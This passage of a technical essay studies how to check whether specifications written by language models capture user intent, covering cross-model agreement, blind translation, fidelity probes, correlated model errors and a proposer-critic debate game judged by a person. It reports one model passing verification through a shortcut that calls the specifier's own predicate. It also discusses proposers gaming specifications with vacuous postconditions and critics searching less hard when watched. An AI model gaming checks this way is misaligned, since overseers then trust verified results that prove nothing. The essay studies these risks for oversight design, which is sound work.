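| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

In one document, one model required an age over 18 and the other an age of at least 18. In another, one model required an age of at least 18 and the other an age under 18. Agreement also depended on document length. When GPT-4.1-mini was paired with itself, agreement fell from 79% for documents with one to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more.

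The specifier had instructions to read literally, while the implementer had to infer what the doctors intended, so the 59.3% figure is not simply the rate at which a model agrees with itself. This difference also makes it impossible to say why swapping GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini changed agreement so much.

One apparent agreement came from a shortcut. GPT-4.1-nano had found no numerical limits in the text, and wrote a method whose only instruction was

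```
eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi);
```

The method calls the specifier's own predicate, so the two results are always equal and Dafny accepts the method whatever the predicate requires. Without it, agreement in that pairing falls from 14.3% to 13.2%. Maji found this case by searching for the predicate's name, which would miss a less direct shortcut.

In another case, the two models agreed on a predicate that no patient could satisfy, which is almost certainly not what the trial's organizers wanted. The study had no human-made answers for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the other agreements were also wrong.

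### Reconstruction and translation back into prose

Consistency checks look for the same kind of disagreement among the documents that describe a single program. *Clover* (2023) checks whether a program, its formal annotations and its docstring agree. Dafny checks the program against the annotations. For the other checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one item from another, such as annotations from the docstring, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares annotations with formal tools, programs by running them on sample inputs, and docstrings with a language model. The first two comparisons are mechanical, but the reconstructions depend on how GPT-4 interprets the text.

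#### Blind translation

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use a simpler check in *claimcheck*. One model translates a formal contract into plain English without seeing the request. A second model then compares the translation with the request without seeing the contract. The researchers separate these steps because they think a model that has just read "sort a list" expects a contract about sorting and may overlook what is missing.

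In one example, a method should remove the front element of an array. Its contract says

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In the translation, the result contains all elements except the last. The judge reports the mismatch between "front" in one text and "last" in the other.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 362 pairs of requests and Dafny contracts and on 2,872 pairs in the languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In some pairs they had introduced an error. In others they had rewritten the formal text without changing its meaning, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing that someone had edited it. The scores are the average of the share of right pairs accepted and the share of wrong pairs rejected:

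| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model sees both texts | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

On Dafny, claimcheck rejected about 8% of the right pairs and accepted 5.5% of the wrong ones. Showing the translating model the request lowered the scores by 0.8 to 3.0 points, which supports withholding it. But most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and on Lean, claimcheck missed more errors than the single model with the list did. The advantage also shrank with stronger judges. When judges were also given the contract, the strongest one did about as well without the translation.

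The errors in this test were deliberate edits, mostly to textbook programs and competition problems. A model's own misreadings may be harder to notice. Translation also cannot fix an ambiguous request such as "find k", because a contract that accepts any match fits the request.

#### Round trips

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a text into logic, back into prose and into logic again, then use a formal tool to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on rules from two Texas legal codes. By an automated measure, the rules that failed the check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. A mistake in the first translation can still pass the check if the prose states it clearly. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise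 warns that round-trip translation is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was right.

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) applies the idea to programs. One model writes a prose specification from a coding session, and another rebuilds the code from that specification alone. The method then compares the two versions using tests, separately derived conditions and a model's judgment. On 72 projects, the rebuilt code scored 5.06 out of 6 on average, and 5.74 after further rounds of improving the specifications. This is good evidence that the specifications leave out little that mattered in the session. But the rebuilt code is judged partly against the original, so a fault that nobody noticed during the session can pass from the original code into the specification and then into the rebuilt version.

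### Fidelity probes

Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, check prose specifications of old business software that a company wants to replace. A model reads the code and writes a question, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, along with its answer. A second model call answers the question from the specification alone, and a third compares the two answers. The fidelity score is the share of questions on which the answers agree. A model then revises the specification where they disagree.

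On 15 programs from a credit-card application, seven revisions raised fidelity from 0.59 to 0.89, measured on 911 questions that the revising model never saw. Most of the gain came from the first revision. If a revision repairs a share $\pi$ of the failures and spoils a share $r$ of the answers that were right, the score changes from $F$ to

$$F' = (1 - r)F + \pi(1 - F).$$

Repairs and new errors balance at $F = \pi/(\pi + r)$. In the last revision, the model repaired 21 answers and made 21 correct ones wrong, so the score stayed the same.

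The same model wrote the questions, judged the answers and revised the text, so the researchers had an expert check samples against the code:

| What the expert checked | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Answers derived from the code | 119 of 120 |
| Verdicts on the first version of the specification | 93 of 120 |
| Verdicts on the final version | 109 of 120 |
| Edits to the specification | 25 of 30 |

The weak points were judging and editing. The system's verdict was wrong in 22.5% of the sampled cases for the first version and in 9% for the last, and one edit in six introduced a false claim. The true error rates may be higher, because the expert could see assessments that an AI system had prepared. In a separate review of 24 reported faults, a majority of five specialists confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and they tied on two.

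Like regression tests, probes treat the code as the standard, so they cannot show whether the code itself is right.

### When independent versions fail together

All these checks are more convincing if the models involved make different mistakes. Engineers proposed having several teams write the same program and taking the majority result, on the assumption that the teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs.

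Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more versions would have failed on about 130 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and two of those inputs each caused eight versions to fail. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes on the same ones. Several versions together could still be more reliable than one, but by much less than if their failures were independent.

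Language models often learn from overlapping data, so there is reason to expect at least as much overlap in their mistakes. Several recent studies have measured it:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers on public benchmarks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This was an extreme pair, but more accurate models generally shared more of their errors.
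- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas it is typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

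None of these studies involved formal specifications. A multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers, so models are more likely to make identical mistakes there than in free writing. But a request such as "find k" also has an obvious wrong reading, and models may choose it for the same reason they choose a tempting wrong option.

### What agreement between models shows

How much agreement is worth depends on how often models are wrong together. Suppose each of two models misreads a share $e$ of requests, both misread a share $w$, and when both are wrong they make the same mistake with probability $s$. The probability that they are wrong when they agree is

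$$\frac{ws}{1 - 2e + w + ws}.$$

Suppose $e$ is 10% and $s$ is 0.87, as in the legal test. If the models err independently, $w$ is 1%, and only about 1% of their agreements are wrong. If they tend to err on the same requests and $w$ is 8%, they agree on 95% of requests, but requiring agreement lowers the error rate only from 10% to about 7%.

A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reflects this difference. It is the share of cases with at least one wrong model in which both models give the same wrong answer. In the example, this share is about 5% for the independent models and 58% for the others. A designer using a second model as a check needs to know this share as well as each model's accuracy.

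Disagreement between models, like disagreement between VeriContest's human reviewers, is a good reason for a person to take another look. Agreement can also point to a fault elsewhere, as it did when eleven VerusEval contracts included a guarantee that the reference lacked. That agreement led the researchers to check the reference, but the reason to change it was that the smallest element of an array must be in the array.

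People who favor such pipelines can reply that varied models and executable checks reduce the risk of shared error. There is some evidence for using varied models. When Erata and colleagues had Qwen and GPT-OSS judge the same specifications as Claude Opus, the three models' judgments showed improvements of 25.5, 27.3 and 31.6 percentage points after three revisions. The gain therefore did not depend on one judge alone, but all three could still share mistakes. The finding that accurate models share more errors also suggests that variety may help less as models improve.

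The input each model receives also matters. In Maji's first design, even two completely different models would have agreed, because they worked from the same list. In claimcheck, the model that translated and the model that judged both came from Anthropic, but the translating model could not adapt its translation to the request because it did not receive the request.

Executable checks are stronger because a concrete case can expose an error in a specification, however many models approved it. Verus-SpecGym's cases exposed 49 faulty specifications that the model judging its own work had approved. But if a model that interprets "find k" as "find any match for k" also writes the test cases, they will contain the same mistake. The expected outputs have to come from someone else, ideally the person who made the request.

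## Making the specification itself the subject of debate

If a person must have the final say on a disputed output, a debate can be arranged to leave that person little else to decide. The proposer and the critic argue about the specification before anyone relies on it, and they narrow each dispute to one concrete case for the person to judge.

### The rules

The proposer commits to a specification with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$. The critic looks for a case in which it departs from the intended behavior, and offers one input $x$ with one output $y$. A machine reports whether $P$ admits $x$ and, if so, whether $Q$ accepts $y$. The judge does not read the specification and rules only on whether $x$ is a valid input and $y$ a right output for it. The critic wins if the report and the ruling disagree:

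| Machine's report | Judge's ruling | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input admitted | Not a valid input | Precondition too weak |
| Input excluded | A valid input | Precondition too strong |
| Output accepted | A wrong output | Postcondition too weak |
| Output rejected | A right output | Postcondition too strong |

The input is a separate question in the rules because some faults do not show up in any accepted output. In the Codeforces task about rectangles, two models' preconditions allowed inputs for which no output could satisfy the postcondition. For such an input, the critic could not have named a wrong output that the specification accepts, but it could have named the input itself.

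Agarwal and colleagues' evaluator could do the machine's job for Verus. When it has to run the specification as Rust code, there is no proof that the code matches the specification, so the debaters might also have to argue about whether the translation is correct.

### The game on leftmost search

Suppose the proposer has written the defective search and wants a specification that the search satisfies. The request is for the leftmost position of k in a sorted array, and every case below uses [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20.

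| Specification | Critic's case | Machine | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Any position that holds k, or -1 if k is absent | Output 3 | Accepts | Wrong output |
| 2. The same, but only for strictly increasing arrays | Output 1 | Excludes the input | Valid input |
| 3. If the result is -1, k is absent; if it is 0 or more, it is the first match | Output -9 | Accepts | Wrong output |
| 4. If the result is -1, k is absent; otherwise it is the first match | Output 2 | Rejects | Wrong output |

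The first three challenges succeed. The second specification is an evasion because it excludes the critic's array instead of ruling out the wrong answer, and the defective search still satisfies it. The third repairs the real fault but doesn't constrain results below -1. The challenge to the fourth fails because the machine and the judge both reject the output 2. The defective search returns 2 on this input, so it no longer verifies.

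The judge never has to interpret an implication or a quantifier, which the reviewers in the studies above often got wrong. The critic is responsible for finding the revealing case.

### What has been tested

No experiment on the complete game appears to have been published. The debaters in the study by Elasky and colleagues argued about programs, not specifications. Other researchers have automated the critic and the machine but replaced the judge with a reference program.

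*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A language model splits the request into single requirements, such as what to return when two elements of a list are equally frequent, and writes tests for each. Once a specification passes these tests, the model invents further cases designed to break it. Lean checks the specification against each case, and if it fails, the system repairs the clause for the requirement concerned. The correct outputs come from a reference program, which a language model may also have written. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on the specification tasks of the Lean benchmark Verina.

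In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more aggressive critic on the same benchmark. They had models write specifications, then asked a stronger model for programs that satisfy those specifications but behave wrongly. If the specification accepted an output from such a program that the reference program did not produce, they kept that output as a new test. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 68.78% to 44.44%. The 86.6% that Ye and colleagues report comes from the original, weaker tests, so it is probably too high.

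These results concern finding counterexamples. The analysis below of how the two sides would behave and where the game would fail is inferred from the game's rules and from studies of its parts.

### Why a failed challenge proves less than a successful one

One case is enough to show that a specification is inadequate, just as one case is enough to show that a program is incorrect. Adequacy is a claim about every case that matters to the dispute, so no single ruling can establish it, and the judge cannot check them all. The only evidence of adequacy the debate can produce is that a capable critic searched for a counterexample and did not find one.

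How much this support is worth depends on the critic. Let $f$ be the share of specifications that are inadequate before the game, and $c$ the probability that the critic finds a fault if there is one. If the judge makes no mistakes, a specification that survives is inadequate with probability

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + 1 - f}.$$

If 30% of specifications are inadequate and the critic finds 90% of the faults, a specification in which it finds no fault still has about a 4% chance of being inadequate. That chance is about 18% if the critic finds half of the faults, and it stays at 30% if the critic finds none, however long it searches.

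To estimate $c$, researchers could plant faults in specifications they trust and count how many the critic finds, much as VerusEval altered contracts to test its input-output cases. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The estimate would also be useless if the critic searched harder in the test than in the debate, for example because it had an interest in letting the proposer win.

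### Lahiri's argument about the user

Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification. A tester can check a program against a specification, but there is no similar document to check the specification against, because the intention exists only in the user's head. If someone wrote the intention down in a second document, that document would also have to be checked against what the user intended.

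His example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might expect [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number. Another might expect [1, 3, 4], leaving out every number that occurred more than once. Both readings have clear formal specifications, and no analysis of either specification can show which one this user meant.

The argument is about authority and does not show that users are reliable. They can misjudge a case, or have no view about it until somebody asks. The argument also allows a user to delegate the decision to something else, as Amazon did when it defined the right behavior of its new authorization engine as whatever the old one did. A machine can then answer questions that would otherwise go to a person.

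The argument implies that a debate judge who is not the user can only predict what the user would say, whether the judge is a weaker AI model or a human who has only the written request. But Lahiri doesn't require the user to read formal logic. The user can settle a dispute over a specification by answering a question like "Is 3 acceptable here?"

### Distinguishing inputs

The idea of asking people about well-chosen cases comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or specifications. A *distinguishing input* is one on which two programs behave differently although they agree on every example so far. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes using distinguishing inputs when a complete specification is unavailable or hard to check against. In the example array, 20 is a distinguishing input for the defective search and a correct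 leftmost search, which return the same results for 10, 24 and 30.

*Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) lists the kinds of query that such systems send to an oracle. A *membership query* checks whether the intended behavior permits a given input-output pair, and a *correctness query* checks whether a whole candidate is right. The judge in the game answers membership queries, which are much easier, and the critic's search substitutes for the correctness query, which nobody can answer directly.

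The end user can also be the oracle, as in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017). *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) cites an earlier finding that showing users inputs on which candidate programs differ, or a paraphrase of the candidate program, made a data-transformation tool more accurate and increased their trust in it. People can also check specifications by looking at examples. The modeling tool Alloy generates examples that satisfy or violate a specification and draws them as diagrams. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), this helps domain experts notice errors and clarify ambiguous requirements.

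Fewer questions are needed if they are chosen well. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, seven answers are enough to narrow 100 candidates to one. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses each program's initial probability to derive limits on the number of questions, even when there are infinitely many possible programs.

But this method can only choose among the candidates it has. If every candidate returns an arbitrary match, comparing them will not reveal that the user wanted the leftmost one. A critic in the game can name any case, so it does not need a rival candidate that gets the case right.

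### TiCoder

TiCoder applies the idea to code written by language models. The user describes a function, and a model generates several candidate programs and tests. The system runs every test on every program and shows the user a test that some programs pass and others fail. The user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function is undefined on this input. TiCoder then discards the programs that contradict the answer and may ask about another test.

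To choose a test $t$, it calculates

$$\frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)},$$

where $G_t^+$ is the set of remaining programs that pass the test and $G_t^-$ the set that fail it. A score of 1 means that the test splits the programs evenly. Suppose the candidates are the defective search, a leftmost search and a rightmost search. A test that expects 0 for k = 10 scores 0, because all three pass. A test that expects 1 for k = 20 scores 1/2, since only the leftmost search passes. If the user approves this second test, only the leftmost search remains.

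#### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested whether this helps people recognize correct code. The study's table lists nine of the 15 participants as academics, although Lahiri's article describes all 15 as professional developers. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task had five candidate programs, one of them correct. The participants had to say whether the assistant had offered a correct program, and if so, which one.

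| Assistant | Mean correctness |
| --- | --- |
| Shows all five programs | 0.40 |
| First asks whether two tests should pass or fail | 0.84 |
| First asks for the right output for two inputs | 0.64 |

Only the difference between the first two assistants was statistically significant. Participants reported a lower mental load with both versions of TiCoder and did not take significantly longer.

In one task, participants' answers depended on how the question was put. They had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the right answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who was shown this answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In the game, the judge always sees a proposed output, which makes the ruling easier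 but may also make a wrong output look acceptable.

The study is small, and the researchers made sure each test would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs. They also gave participants a description of what the function should do, so the result is about judging code against a stated intention. Nobody in the study tried to mislead the participants.

#### Simulated users

Larger experiments with TiCoder replaced the user with a reference program. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the system needed an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on another before it proposed a test that matched the intended behavior. In the 2024 study, five pass-or-fail answers raised the share of problems that GPT-4-turbo solved on the first benchmark from 69.8% to 83.1%. Fakhoury and colleagues treat such gains as an upper bound because real users,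 unlike a reference program, can be unsure or mistaken about what they want.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* applies the same kind of question to specifications, using a tool called Monty. Monty translates an English sentence about a Java method into several formal assertions, and keeps the best one that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates. It then looks for a case where the two differ. For example, one sentence says that, after an insertion, the list holds the inserted element at the given position. Two translations of it differ only if the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing object, because one of them then causes an error. The user would decide which translation is right, but the researchers simulated the answers here too.

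### Requests with several reasonable readings

If the request says only "find k", a judge who did not write it cannot know whether 3 is a correct output for the example array. A judge forced to answer yes or no would have to guess, and the side with the more persuasive account of what the user wanted would win.

The judge therefore needs a third answer, such as the "Ambiguity-Fail" verdict in *AgentRFC* (2026), which checks protocols for communication between AI agents. When its tool finds a counterexample, the researchers decide whether the specification, the implementation or their own formal model is at fault. They reserve "Ambiguity-Fail" for cases that the source documents do not settle.

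In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) studied 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the task description. In their system, one agent turns the description into a Lean specification, another translates the tests, and a third connects the two so that Lean can prove a conflict. In 51 of the tasks, the altered test concerned behavior that the description never specifies. The right verdict for these is "inconclusive", but the system certified a conflict in about a third of its runs on tests of this kind. Lean had checked each proof, but the rule that the test violated cannot have come from the description.

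A judge may also fail to use the third answer, "inconclusive". When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the tasks directly, by a majority of five votes, it never returned that answer and passed 39.8% of the altered tasks as free of conflict. SpecGuard, using the same model, passed 8.1%. Holding back only the tasks in which SpecGuard detected a conflict would still have stopped 6% of the unaltered tasks, and holding back the inconclusive ones too would have raised this to about 24%.

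In the game, a ruling of "undetermined" should send the question to the user, and the answer should become part of the specification. The critic should get some credit for finding the ambiguity. Otherwise it would gain more by arguing that its own reading is the only possible one.

### Cases the judge cannot assess

Some cases have a definite right answer that the judge does not know. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a user asked for the 100th prime number. In such a case the judge already knows what the code is meant to do, so the user is no better placed to answer than the judge.

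The critic can often find a small counterexample. To show that a specification of leftmost search allows any match, it can search for 20 in [20, 20] and give the output 1, the index of the second 20. If no small counterexample exists, the debaters can argue about the computation step by step, as in doubly-efficient debate, though the judge may be unable to find the false step in an obfuscated argument.

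Industrial systems offer harder cases. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) gave engineers at Bosch counterexamples from a model checker, a tool that searches a system's possible behaviors for violations of a specification. The engineers had to name the behavior that should have occurred instead. Only six of the 13 participants tried using the tool's raw output alone, and four were right. With an added explanation, nine tried and seven were right. The explanations seem to have encouraged more people to answer, but too few people answered to show that the explanations also made the answers more accurate.

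### Faults that no single pair shows

The game works only if a bad specification permits some output that looks wrong by itself, which is not always the case. A program that shuffles a deck of cards may return any order, so every output is right. If the program returns the same order every time, it is defective, but no single input-output pair reveals this.

Information leaks can have the same form. Suppose the task and its specification accept any match, and the program can also read a secret bit. For k = 20 in the example array, it returns 1 if the bit is 0 and 2 if the bit is 1. Both answers are right, but anyone who knows how the program works can infer the bit from its answer. To expose the leak, the critic has to present two runs that differ only in the secret bit, and the judge has to rule on both together. The rules could allow this, but the specification would then also have to compare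 runs.

An input-output pair doesn't include timing. A program that scans a sorted array from the left returns the same positions as a binary search, but on an array of a million elements it may take a million steps instead of about 20. If the time limit is part of the task, the recorded output can include the number of steps. Actual running time is harder to judge because it also depends on the computer and what else is running on it. If a program never finishes, the critic has no output to put into a pair.

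A specification can also match the request exactly but still rest on a false assumption about the environment. The leftmost-search contract assumes a sorted array. If the rest of the system sometimes supplies [3, 2, 3], the judge will correctly rule that this input is outside the task, and the critic will lose, even though the system will fail in use. The debaters need to examine the callers to determine whether the assumption holds. Similarly, another part of the program might change the array during the search, and then the pair no longer has one definite input.

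Current tools mostly avoid these problems by limiting their scope. Biyani and Dvijotham restrict SpecGuard to behavior that inputs and outputs can represent, which leaves out side effects, concurrency and termination. Lahiri lists side effects, mutable state and concurrency among the open problems.

### Judge error

A specification has to survive every challenge, so even a small error rate adds up. If the judge wrongly condemns 5% of right cases, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that ten challenges strike down an adequate specification is

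$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

With 20 challenges, the risk is 64%. It may be higher in practice, because the critic can look for cases that the judge is likely to misunderstand instead of choosing them at random. One example is the list [1, 2, 4, 6], which half of the TiCoder participants got wrong when they had to supply the answer.

Requiring two judges to condemn a case would reduce the 40% to about 2.5%, but only if their mistakes are independent. It would also let more bad specifications pass, because if each judge independently recognizes a real counterexample 80% of the time, both will do so only 64% of the time.

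Another option is to penalize failed challenges. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for a successful challenge and loses $c$ points for a failed one. A baseless challenge that succeeds 5% of the time scores $0.05 - 0.95c$ on average, which is negative once $c$ exceeds about 0.053. A real counterexample that the judge recognizes 80% of the time still has a positive average score as long as $c$ is below 4. A wide range of penalties therefore deters baseless challenges without deterring good ones, though the range narrows if the critic can find cases on which the judge errs more often. Limiting the critic to its single best case would have a similar effect and would keep the chance of wrongly rejecting an adequate specification at 5%.

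### Who should write the specification, and when

A proposer who is rewarded for verified programs gains from a specification that is easy to satisfy. The verifier will not reject such a specification. OpenJML, for example, accepts even `ensures true`, as Misu and colleagues note. The proposer can also gain from a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. The game discourages both tactics only to the extent that the critic can find the resulting faults.

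A critic rewarded when programs fail would have the opposite incentive. It could demand the leftmost match when any match would do, and a correct program would then fail to verify. So whichever side writes the specification, the other should be able to challenge it as too weak or too strict.

The user has the authority to write the specification but usually lacks the time or training. A practical alternative is a third model that has no stake in the program and does not see it. SpecGuard similarly withholds the tests from the agent that writes the specification, because a specification derived from a faulty test would repeat the fault. Its specifications proved equivalent to human-written references on 180 of 187 small programming tasks. There is no comparable evidence for large projects, and an independent author can still misread the request.

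The specification should be settled before the proposer reveals a program. Otherwise the proposer can answer each counterexample, even without bad intent, by adjusting the specification to match what the program already does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with C programs, repeatedly repairing a specification alongside a wrong program could shift the specification toward the program's fault.

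Some later changes to the specification should be allowed, because writing the program may expose a real mistake in it. But a change should require a new ruling from the judge or the user on a concrete case, and the program's failure to verify should not be enough. The new version should also have to agree with every earlier ruling, which a machine can check in seconds. The critic might hold back a counterexample until the proposer has put work into a program, so it should get a larger reward for reporting a fault early than for reporting it late.
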